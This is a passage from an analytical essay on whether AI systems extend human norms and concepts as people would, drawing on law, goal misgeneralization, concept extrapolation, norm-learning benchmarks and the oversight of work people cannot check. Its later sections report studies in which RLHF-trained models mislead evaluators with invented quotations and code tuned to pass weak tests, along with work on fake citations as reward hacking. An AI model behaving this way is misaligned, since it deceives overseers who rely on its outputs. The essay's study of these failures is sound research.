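Douglas also argued by analogy that if the government had built an elevated railway over the farm at the height of the bombers, it would clearly have taken something, even if no part of the railway touched the ground. He cited a New York case in which a landowner won against a telephone company that had strung a wire over the land without touching the soil. The Court held that flights over private land count as a taking only if they are low and frequent enough to interfere directly with the use of the land, and that these flights were.

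The result resembles what many participants chose for Hank, in that the act may go ahead but the owner must be paid. But the Court reached it by interpreting a constitutional right to compensation, not by imagining a negotiation. The government had also already conceded that it would have to pay if its flights made the land uninhabitable.

Two of the seven justices who took part disagreed. Hugo Black, joined by Harold Burton, accepted that the old doctrine could not govern the air, but he compared the bombers to cars on a highway, whose noise is not a taking of the houses beside it. He quoted a lower-court judge who recalled that horses once bolted at the sight of trains and said that a farmer's chickens have to get used to his tractor. Both sides drew analogies with railways, but Douglas thought of a structure over the farm and Black of a disturbance beside it, and they came to opposite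 conclusions.

### Whether a new domain needs new norms

In *Causby*, the judges adapted general property law to a new technology. When the internet arrived, people disputed whether that is usually enough. Easterbrook (1996), a federal judge, argued in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* that the internet did not need its own body of law. He said law students would understand cases about selling horses, racing them and being kicked by them better if they studied contracts, property and injuries in general than if they studied a collection of horse cases. He thought the same general principles would adapt to cyberspace. He also doubted that lawyers could design good rules for a technology they barely understood. They had not even settled how copyright applied to the photocopier, a question on which the Supreme Court had split four to four.

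Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that general norms can depend on facts that change when people go online. One example is the rule against selling pornography to children. A shop clerk can usually see that a customer is a child, but people running websites in the 1990s had no such way to tell. Hardly anyone doubted the norm, but it had relied on sellers seeing their customers, which nobody had needed to write into it. Lawmakers had to make adults prove their age, have children's browsers identify them as children, or accept that the rule would often fail, and each choice would burden different people.

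Easterbrook's argument is strong where the new domain leaves such supporting facts in place, as with a fraudulent sale, which is much the same by e-mail as by post. But Lessig's example shows that a delegate can know a norm, agree with it and apply it faithfully, yet miss that the facts that made it work are gone. To extend the norm, a delegate would have to notice what is missing as well as understand the norm's purpose. The photocopier is a harder case for Easterbrook, because judges had general principles there too and still could not agree on what followed from them.

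### When there is no shared answer

Disagreement of this kind limits how accurately any delegate can guess what someone wants. If a delegate had to predict what a randomly chosen participant in the experiment with Steve would want, knowing nothing else about that person, its best guess would be the most popular answer, to accept and pay only Steve. That guess would be wrong 57.7 percent of the time. The delegate could reduce this error only by knowing the particular person or asking them, not by understanding people in general better.

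People plausibly disagree more as cases become stranger, because they have fewer shared examples to reason from, but the evidence is thin. Levine and colleagues used only strange cases, with no ordinary ones for comparison. Disputes reach the Supreme Court partly because they are hard. The surrogates became less accurate in less familiar situations, but that could reflect poorer guessing rather than wider disagreement.

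The principal may not have an answer either, just as Hart's lawmakers did not. The delegate's choice can then help form the wish it was supposed to predict. For example, a family that gets used to a grandfather who comments on everything may come to feel that it wanted this all along.

### Time to revise

People have usually had years to correct a bad extension. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, and the Supreme Court decided *Causby* in 1946. Even then, Douglas declined to say exactly where the owner's airspace ended. He sent the case back because the lower court had not established how often the planes could fly, how low, or whether the arrangement was permanent. Black objected mainly that a constitutional ruling would make it harder for Congress to adjust the rules as aviation grew. Neither he nor Douglas thought this revision was final,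 but they disagreed about who should make the next one.

The people who made these rules also lived with the results. Judges and legislators owned houses and travelled by plane, and a farmer with dead chickens knew something was wrong and could go to court. The Causbys still lost their business before the Court ruled, but the problems appeared one airport at a time. If a company sells the simulated grandfather to ten thousand families, the same mistaken extension of a norm could reach all of them in a week, before any of them can find out how the others feel about it.

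## Whether an AI extends human concepts as people would

Both people and AIs apply concepts learned from old cases to new ones. People can also rely on the shared reactions that Cavell wrote about, whereas an AI has to work from the record of what people have said and done. That record contains no answer for a truly new case. It may contain answers to many related cases, but many different concepts can fit all of those answers equally well.

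### When several rules fit the same cases

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to score treatments. For each past patient, the AI has two numbers out of ten: how satisfied the patient reports being, and how well the patient actually is. It also has the score that doctors gave the treatment. The AI looks for a rule of the form

score = a × (reported satisfaction) + b × (health)

In every past case, the satisfaction and health ratings happened to be the same as the doctors' score. The records are therefore fitted perfectly by the weights (1, 0), which count only what patients report, by (0, 1), which count only health, and by any other pair that adds up to 1. Then a new drug leaves patients cheerful but very ill, with a 9 for satisfaction and a 2 for health.

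| Weights (a, b) | Familiar patient (6 and 6) | New drug (9 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 | 9 |
| (0, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 6 | 5.5 |
| (2, −1) | 6 | 16 |

The last rule counts good health against a treatment, yet nobody could tell from the records that it is wrong. Even a million more patients of the same kind would not help, but a single patient whose reported health differs from their actual health would. If someone reports a 4 but is really a 6, and the doctors score the treatment 6, then (0, 1) is the only rule of this form that still fits.

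An AI that has agreed with people in every known case may still disagree with them in the next one. This is a risk in any distribution shift, where the cases a system meets differ from those it learned from. The problem resembles open texture, except that people may know exactly what they want, such as a drug that makes patients healthy, and the AI has still not learned it.

Trained agents can learn a different goal from the one people intended. *CoinRun* is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents that failed typically ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed it. They had learned to reach the end of the level, which had earned the same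 reward as reaching the coin throughout training.

More varied training reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough to make an agent look for coins anywhere. It is encouraging that so little variety was needed, but the researchers already knew which two goals they had to distinguish. In a novel domain, designers would have to vary features that nobody yet knows are important.

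### Noticing that a concept has split

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wanted AI systems to notice such splits. In 2020 he named the problem model splintering. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues describe it as a change in conditions so large that previously valid definitions and concepts no longer hold. For example, the word "mother" splintered when egg donation and surrogacy arrived.

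Armstrong suggested that an AI can look for splintering whenever its picture of the world becomes more detailed. It carries its old goal over to the new picture in every natural way it can find and compares the results on the cases it now faces. If the results agree, it can go on as before, but if they differ as widely as 9, 2 and 5.5, it should become cautious or ask somebody. The AI only has to get from its present concept of health to the next one, so it doesn't need a definition that holds in every possible world.

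For any new case, someone can write a rule that matches all the old cases but gives an absurd answer to the new one. If such rules counted, the AI would find disagreement everywhere and never stop asking. Armstrong excludes them by requiring that an extension be simple or natural, though he admits that these terms are loose. Which extensions seem natural to a person depends on the shared reactions that Cavell described, so the method needs some shared background before it can start. The AI also has to track the right features, because the new drug will look excellent if the hospital records only what patients report.

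Armstrong also distinguishes two reasons for a split. The AI may not have learned enough about what people want, in which case asking them will help. Or people may have no settled wish, as Hart's lawmakers had none about the toy car, and may make up an answer on the spot when asked.

Armstrong calls handling a split well "concept extrapolation". The collection *concept extrapolation key posts* defines it as the skill of taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. The general situation can be extreme, such as having to define a human being in terms of quantum fields. By the time of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he had moved from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to a startup, Aligned AI, to work on this.

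In 2023 the company tried its Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE, on the coin game. It worked as follows:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right, as before.
2. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mostly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward there and no hint about what would earn one.
3. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training, and produced two candidate goals. One matched reaching the end of the level, and the other matched getting the coin.
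4. A person looked at a picture typical of each goal and chose the right one.
5. The agent practised for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen goal as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues then tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50 |
| Standard training | 59.13 |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42 |
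| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70 |

An agent that moves haphazardly to the right picks up more than half the coins by accident, so the standard agent's score doesn't show that it was looking for them. In one level, the standard agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The ACE agent went back for the coin in the same situation. Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE can "solve" this challenge. That is generous, because the agent misses more than a quarter of the coins, although it may have died on the way to some of them.

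The agent that averaged the two goals had no human help, and it did fairly well because the goals seldom conflict. A character can usually collect the coin and then reach the end. Averaging works less well in the hospital, where a drug that leaves patients very ill still gets a respectable 5.5.

The best agent needed a person who could tell which of two pictures showed what she wanted, which anyone who has seen the game can do. In terms of the two conditions for forgiving delegation, ACE improved the AI's guesses by relying on a human ability to recognise a wrong one. It would help much less if the principal couldn't tell which picture was right.

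The company presented the result as a breakthrough in AI safety, according to *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023). Armstrong and colleagues hoped that ACE could grow into a full solution, but their evidence came from one simple game. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it arrives at its candidate goals, which is probably the hardest step. Two candidates were enough in a game where only two things ever coincided, but an ordinary word like "helpful" may need many more, because what people call helpful has always coincided with thousands of other things.

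### Extensions that may be right only for people

Armstrong's coin test had a correct answer, which the people running it knew. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* considers what happens when there may be no correct answer. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but writes that he speaks only for himself and that the company has not reviewed the essay.

Carlsmith says that philosophers often start from people's judgments about familiar cases, propose a general principle, and test it on strange cases. When the principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems weaker, hoping to end with principles and judgments that fit together. This method is usually called reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith argues that an AI will have to do something similar whenever it applies a concept such as honesty to a decision that no person has ever faced, and sometimes it will not be able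 to ask anyone first.

He thinks the following four things are plausible in many such cases:

- No way of extending the concept is objectively correct.
- People nevertheless care which way it goes.
- They do not understand very well how they want it to go.
- The way they want it to go is complicated and contingent, meaning that people with a different history or psychology would have wanted something else.

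His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will give different answers, and even people who start from the same values may refine them differently and reach different answers. Someone may still want the question settled in a particular way because that way is, as he puts it, "ours", without being able to say what that way is.

People often care about a method they cannot describe. Most people cannot state the grammar of their own language, but they still wince at a sentence that breaks it. This suggests that an AI could learn the method by watching for such reactions, as long as people understand what they are reacting to.

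If the four claims hold, teaching an AI to extend moral concepts is less like teaching it chemistry and more like bringing it up in a culture. Carlsmith therefore says "human-like" philosophy rather than "good" or "correct" philosophy. He accepts that people also differ on how to extend these concepts, and may still differ after long reflection. He treats this as a version of a question AI alignment faces anyway, which is whose wishes an AI should follow. That is reasonable when an AI acts for a single principal, but it doesn't help much when a company has to choose one behaviour for millions of users who may disagree. The participants who judged the plan to paint Steve's house, for example, split almost evenly between two answers.

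Carlsmith also gives several reasons not to exaggerate the problem. The features that make a case strange often make it matter less. A self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation may or may not be alive, but it lacks most of what makes people care about living things. People also often get philosophical questions wrong, usually without serious consequences. And an AI's concept of honesty need not match the human one exactly, as long as the AI behaves honestly in the cases that matter. But he thinks small differences do show up in some of the cases that matter most, and his main example is manipulation.

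### Knowing how people would extend a concept, and doing it

Carlsmith divides the task into two parts. An AI must be able to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. It must also be disposed to do that kind when it acts, rather than another kind it could do equally well.

He expects AI to gain this capability by default, eventually, because an AI that is better than people at everything will also know how they would extend their ethics to a new case. He thinks the main difficulty is whether it would act on that knowledge. Zhao and colleagues' models already showed a small gap between knowing and acting when a reminder alone improved their compliance.

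Carlsmith gives two reasons why the disposition might be harder to train in philosophy than in other subjects where people struggle to check the work. First, if there is a right way to reason about a question such as whether a new technology is safe, an AI may learn it from training in related subjects, but that training would not teach it a distinctively human way of reasoning. Second, philosophy lacks feedback from events. Developers can train a forecaster on old forecasts whose outcomes are now known, but no outcome shows that a moral judgment was correct. Carlsmith is tentative about both reasons and unsure how distinctive human reasoning about ethics is.

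A critical commenter on Carlsmith's essay disputes its order of priorities, arguing that AI systems might overtake people in most fields while their philosophy still lags or is subtly distorted, and that by then it could be too late to stop. Carlsmith concedes that the timing matters, because people will rely on less advanced systems for safety research long before any superintelligence exists. The commenter also notes that human philosophers, even within one tradition, disagree so much that many of them must be wrong. An AI that copied them faithfully would copy their mistakes, and somebody would have to decide which philosophers it should copy.

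Carlsmith's own first claim raises a further problem for expecting the capability by default. Predicting what people would endorse on reflection is well defined only if reflection would lead them to a particular conclusion. If their conclusion might depend on which argument they heard first, even a superintelligence would have no single answer to predict. It could identify the possible conclusions, but it would have to choose among them, and it could also determine which one people reached by choosing which argument to present. In such cases, capability and disposition are hard to separate.

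### Whether capable learners converge on the same concepts

Some researchers think human concepts are much less contingent than this. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the world itself favours certain concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. Most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away from it. For example, a person can predict whether a pan of water will scald a hand from little more than its temperature, without knowing the position of every molecule. Any learner with limited memory, whether a person, a machine or an alien, would have good reason to remember the temperature and forget the rest.

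Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea about neural networks in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They hypothesized that as networks become more capable, they increasingly agree on which things are alike, even if one learned from pictures and another from text, because they are all modelling the same reality.

If this is right, an AI could acquire much of the sense of similarity that Cavell thought people rely on, without sharing their bodies or upbringing. The coin game illustrates on a small scale why it might be right. A wider range of experience rules out more wrong concepts, and a capable model has a very wide range of experience.

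Convergence would not solve the hospital's problem, though. The AI there already shares the doctors' concepts of satisfaction and health, and measures both correctly. It could still give the new drug a 9, because the records never showed which of the two it was supposed to care about. Shared concepts make it possible for an AI to extend a goal as people would, but they don't make it adopt that goal, so they mainly affect its capability.

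The argument is also stronger for some concepts than for others. The concept of temperature is useful to anything that predicts the physical world, while the concept of disgrace is useful mainly to beings that live in families and gossip about one another. Carlsmith similarly suggests that alien species might well converge on how to assess a dangerous technology, but that convergence on ethics is less plausible.

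A good reply is that human habits are part of the world too, and a model that has to predict human writing needs the concept of disgrace whether or not an alien would. A contingent concept can therefore be learnable. But the model then converges on the human record, which has gaps where nobody has met the case. Even people who share a concept in everyday use can disagree about how it applies to a very strange case. Two people may both want to stay healthy and agree about every illness they have heard of, but disagree about whether replacing their organs one by one with machines would keep them healthy.

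Whether an AI extends human concepts as people would is better tested with cases it cannot have read about. Chatbots' answers about bizarre situations often seem humane, but people have written a great deal of science fiction and many philosophical thought experiments, along with their reactions to both, so a bizarre case may still be familiar to the model.

### Learning norms that a group already has

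Two studies from 2026 meet that requirement by inventing norms. Gillian Hadfield, who compared an AI's objective to an incomplete contract, co-wrote both. In each study, a group already has a norm that a newcomer doesn't know, and the group reacts when the newcomer breaks it. Neither study tests a domain without norms, where the newcomer would have no norm to discover and nobody to correct it. They test whether models can pick up an unfamiliar part of a shared background, which is a more modest skill.

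*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places models in a simulated community, such as a café or a clothing shop laid out on a grid. Six to ten characters move around running their own errands. The model controls one of them and has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community also has a hidden norm. Nothing physically stops a character from breaking it, but any that does gets a red X that everyone can see.

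The 50 norms are deliberately pointless, so that a model cannot guess them from what it knows about real cafés. They fall into four groups:

- **Access:** where a character may go, such as which door to leave by.
- **Procedure:** how or when it may act, such as having to visit a certain spot before sitting down.
- **Coordination:** how it must behave around others, such as queueing in a zigzag.
- **Allocation:** who gets what, such as reserving some seats for characters in a certain colour of shirt.

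The model has 200 steps in which to watch, act and write down what it believes the norm is. At least one other character breaks the norm during this time, which gives the model an example to learn from. Li and colleagues then reset the scene and test whether the model can finish its errand without breaking the norm, using only its final belief. The shortest route in each test always breaks the norm, so a model that ignores the norm and heads straight for its goal fails.

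These are the shares of tests in which each newcomer completed the errand and never broke the norm, in a layout it had already seen:

| Newcomer | Access (%) | Procedure (%) | Coordination (%) | Allocation (%) | All norms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
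| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

The errands themselves were easy, and Opus 5 achieved 95.7 percent of its goals. In a layout it had never seen, it still scored 51.3 percent with no violations, so most of what it did learn carried over. Smaller open models scored between 0 and 4 percent.

The fourth row is the most informative because it shows that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 44.0 to 90.7 percent once it knew the norm. The model was able and willing enough to follow these norms, but it lacked the ability to work them out. In Carlsmith's terms this is mostly a failure of capability, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models often failed to use norms they already knew. Fixing one of these problems might not fix the other.

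Fifty people each tried two norms from a random sample of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. The 88.0 percent in the human row counts only the best attempt at each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. The best of four attempts by Opus 5 would presumably also beat 55.3 percent, so the human figure doesn't show whether an average person is ahead of the models, or by how much.

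The way the models learned is more worrying than their scores. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol once believed that characters had to keep their distance from anyone in another group. It saw other characters make 173 moves that contradicted this without any penalty, but kept the belief until it received a red X itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

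A delegate that learns a limit only by crossing it is tolerable in a café where the penalty is a red X, but less so where a mistake is serious or permanent. It is useless when nobody notices the violation, because it then gets no red X to learn from.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most effective training, which combined choosing permitted actions with judging the actions of others, raised its score from 0 to 13.7 percent, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching. A larger model might gain more.

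### Telling a norm from a habit

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of community, in which AI agents discuss difficult exam questions. The agents share their reasoning only with those who follow a writing norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble" or writing more than 400 words. If a newcomer breaks the norm, the others answer "No response" without explaining why. People often exclude others without explanation too, and this gives the newcomer much less information than a red X at the moment of the offence.

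Newcomers that could only look back over past discussions largely failed to follow any of the 48 norms, even when a frontier model wrote their replies. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component for norms, which studied how the others wrote, put the norm into words in some versions, and edited the newcomer's reply to match. This helped considerably, but the results varied widely with the kind of norm and the model used for the component.

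The more revealing test added habits that nobody enforced. For example, an agent might write everything in lowercase when the norm was to include a smiley face. Models that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. When the component had to describe the norm in words, it tended to list the habits as if they were required too. Versions that compared accepted replies with rejected ones did somewhat better but still copied the habits.

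Copying too much can be sensible, and children often copy pointless actions because they suspect a norm is involved. Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which children copied less when doing so had a downside for them, and they ran an equivalent test on the models. They limited replies to 200 words, told the models about the limit, and gave the other agents wasteful habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. Nearly all versions became much worse at both answering the exam questions and following the norm. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, lost more than half its performance on each.

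Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying, because accuracy fell especially steeply for those that had copied most before. That is plausible, but a 200-word limit could also lower accuracy somewhat by itself. No children or adults took part in this study, so the contrast with people comes from other experiments with quite different tasks.

Li and colleagues ran a similar check in their simulated community and got the opposite result. For eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, they gave all the other characters an additional habit that carried no penalty. The model still scored 100 percent on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. However, it was already good at these norms, and a visible red X makes it fairly clear which behaviour the group objects to. The agents in the discussion had only silence to interpret, and copying one more mannerism in writing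 takes almost no effort.

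## When people cannot see that a gap was filled wrongly

Much of the work people might give an AI has nothing to mark mistakes, so when the AI fills a gap wrongly, people can miss it. This can happen in four ways.

Suppose that a town asks an AI to redesign its waterworks, and that the AI gets something wrong.

1. The work is too complex. The control software runs to two million lines, and the town's engineers cannot read it all.
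2. The harm appears late. The new treatment slowly corrodes the old pipes, and lead reaches the taps after eight years.
3. Nobody asks the right question. The engineers test everything on their list, but the list doesn't include whether a stranger with a phone could cut off the hospital's supply.
4. Somebody chose the result because it looked good. The AI produced fifty designs, and the council picked the one with the most convincing report.

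More engineers would help with the software, and asking one good question would protect the hospital. The pipes are a harder case because the water really is clean on opening day. Developers face the same difficulty when they train an AI on people's immediate reactions, because they reward an answer before anyone knows how it turned out. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight about the outcome during training.

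Choosing by appearance is the most awkward of the four because extra checking can give false confidence. Suppose an AI writes 100 reports, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer can spot 15 of those 20. He rejects the 15 and passes the other 85, so the share of wrong reports falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent, which is a worthwhile improvement. But he cannot tell that the remaining five are wrong, and rereading them will only make him more confident. If the developer then trains the AI to write more reports like the 85, the training rewards those five errors along with the good work.

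In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure and expect it to concentrate an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect "alien mistakes", which reviewers miss because people seldom make them. For example, an AI might write a test for whether another model is scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to that model.

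People have lived with hidden errors before. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance thought to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give it up. The wrong theory did little damage in the meantime, but being wrong about a town's pipes for eight years would do more.

### The question nobody asks

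John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* illustrates the third way. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as promised, he shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. He never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have told him that it could. The plans can't be withdrawn, and anyone can now use them to build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

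The generator passes every test that its owner knows to run. Wentworth concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions, because powerful AI is most valuable for problems that people don't understand, and people are likely to miss the dangers in those problems. He would rather have designers deal with a danger once, as with a table saw that stops when it touches skin, than rely on every user every time. Even if each user has only a one in a thousand chance of missing a vital question, the chance that at least one of a thousand users misses it is about 63 percent.

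A commenter replied that no tool is safe in this sense, and that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen. If users keep getting better at asking, the total number of disasters could stay small. That is a fair answer for dangers people can learn about from small accidents, but the first accident with a garage bomb might be a large one.

Another commenter thought the story was about misuse and the remedy was to control who can use such models. This is partly right, since the harm requires somebody who wants a bomb. But the person who published the plans meant well, so limiting the model to well-meaning people would not have stopped him.

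A further comment describes a case in which 99 percent of the people capable of inventing the generator would notice the danger and keep quiet. All the published instructions would then come from the other 1 percent, so a model that imitates human writing would imitate the people who failed to notice the danger.

The story damages the idea of a shared background less than it first appears to. The task was far beyond the owner, but the missing norm was ordinary. Any decent engineer who knew about the bomb would have mentioned it without being asked. The model had the information, and the owner would have understood the warning at once, but the model was not disposed to offer it. An ordinary human concern would have been enough to prevent the disaster, even on this superhuman task.

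*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, describes cases where shared human background would not be enough. It imagines memoirs by humans who serve ants, as a superintelligent AI might serve people, and who do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. Then the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason. Nothing in the ants' concepts had prompted the humans to study disease, so they don't know what to do, or even whether to respond, and they carry on with their tasks while the colonies collapse.

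In the later memoirs, Conitzer varies what the humans may do:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Anything that gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to spear them |
| Study the world, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Give the ants information, but not intervene | They can tell the ants where food is, but cannot explain infection |
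| Act only in ways that ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not develop an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | They guard the Earth from other planets, and the ants can never leave it |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council argues about theories of ant preferences and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

The anteater farms are worse than the fusion generator in that the ants could not have asked about them beforehand, and nobody could explain to the ants afterwards what was wrong with them. The council has a different problem. Conitzer doubts there is a fact about what ants would want if they understood physics, because such ants would have to be different from what they are. Hart's lawmakers had not decided about the toy car, but they could have understood the question.

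Conitzer does not claim that the gap between AI and people will be as wide as the gap between people and ants. He suggests that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, perhaps one whose reasoning people could follow with a lot of effort and help. He doubts that everything important is within human reach, and mentions quantum physics, which people still lack a good intuitive understanding of after a century. But physicists can test its predictions very precisely without that intuition. People can also ask questions, write down the answers and divide a long explanation among thousands of specialists. Ants cannot do this, so they are an extreme case. Much of what people may soon delegate probably involves dangers that one question would not expose but that an explanation could convey.

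### Trusting doctors and mechanics

People already pay for work that they cannot judge. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, by the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), discusses what are now called credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot easily assess even after using them. One of its examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. A driver whose car runs well again doesn't know whether it needed the new part. The expert who diagnoses the problem often also sells the remedy, so he has a reason to exaggerate.

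This arrangement works tolerably well because several things limit the damage. A patient can sue, ask another doctor or complain to a medical board, and a surgeon with a bad reputation attracts fewer patients. Most surgeons also don't want to perform unnecessary operations.

All of these except the surgeon's own concern depend on somebody who can recognise bad work. The patient cannot tell whether the appendix was healthy, but a pathologist can, and so can a surgeon called as an expert witness. Buyers of a credence good therefore rely on the profession to judge it. If no person can judge what an AI did, courts and medical boards have no expert to call.

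Many AI tasks have not reached that point, and the usual safeguards partly apply to them. An AI has no money or licence to lose, but a court can hold its developer or the business that uses it liable. This gives them a reason to check its work, though only for harm that somebody might trace back to the AI.

People can now easily get a second opinion by putting the same question to another model, but two models with similar training may make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect the outputs of AIs doing research to be more correlated than those of human researchers, because the AIs share training data and methods and are sometimes the same model. A second opinion also helps only if the principal can weigh it against the first.

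Reputation may work less well for AI too. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) compares two experiments, one on advising and one on medicine, in which people relied on a human expert who in some versions had AI support. When the expert made errors, people rated him lower on all eight measures the experiments shared, while their trust in the AI changed comparatively little. This may be fair if they took the errors to be the expert's own. But if people generally blame the human in such a team, the AI's mistakes do less damage to its developer's reputation.

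Examiners can test an AI model in a way they cannot test a surgeon. They can give it a thousand cases with known answers overnight, then run the same cases again with a single detail changed. This works only where somebody knows the answers, and only if the model behaves in the test as it does at work. Whether the second condition held was AISI's main doubt about its own results with Astra.

That leaves the expert's own concern for the patient, which works even when nobody is watching. It matters most where the other safeguards fail, so the case for giving an AI something like human concerns gets stronger as its work gets harder to check. But when the work is harder to check, it is also harder to tell whether the developers have succeeded in giving the AI those concerns.

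### Experiments on judging work above one's level

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is probably the best-known experimental study of this subject. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on the answers that people prefer. The study's models were small and are now several generations old, so it is best read as history.

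One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words or word fragments, and to argue for the choice. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task was programming. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

During training, an automatic judge stood in for the human ones. For the story questions, it was a model trained either on human judgments from the same task or on general preferences from a public website. For programming, it accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests each. Wen and colleagues then compared how people judged the models before and after this training:

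| Task and automatic judge | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Human judgments that were wrong, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific judge | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Story questions, general judge | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

The models' answers barely became more correct, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the trained models invented or cherry-picked quotations from the story and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to write.

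Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and raised serious doubts about the set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The automatic judge for the story questions never received the story. The model received only the story's opening, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer. In those cases it could not learn to answer correctly, so it could improve its score only by learning to sound right. In their own run of the original set-up, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

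They then gave both the model and the general judge the full story, replaced the model with a newer one and let it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the judge's scores no longer rose while accuracy fell. That pattern was also absent when they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, although the model then learned little. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the pattern.

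Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. Their criticism mainly casts doubt on the size of the effect and on the claim that ordinary training produces it.

In the faulty design, as in a superhuman task, the automatic judge lacked what it needed to recognise the truth. But the model lacked it too, whereas an AI that outperforms people would often have the right answer. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected version, both the model and the judge could find the truth. Neither study paired a model that has the right answer with a judge that cannot recognise it, which is the combination that matters most here.

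More recent work suggests that people rely on surface features when they cannot judge an answer's substance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a language model can easily produce. The evaluators also reported overwhelming mental effort, which may have pushed them towards such shortcuts. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that developers who collect people's preferences tend to skip this expensive step.

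Expertise helps, but less than one might hope. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that assesses videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in some of its assessments and asked experts to check the assessments. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. If 100 of 1,000 assessments were wrong, experts with these rates would catch 44 errors, miss 56 and object to 90 correct assessments. About two out of three objections would be mistaken, so a busy school might well start ignoring the objections.

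The experts also seldom acted on what they noticed. They changed their own ratings in 21 percent of cases where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right. That is partly reassuring, since the AI's errors misled few of them. But it means that spotting a mistake and correcting it are separate steps, and a principal can fail at either.

### When a computer checks the proof

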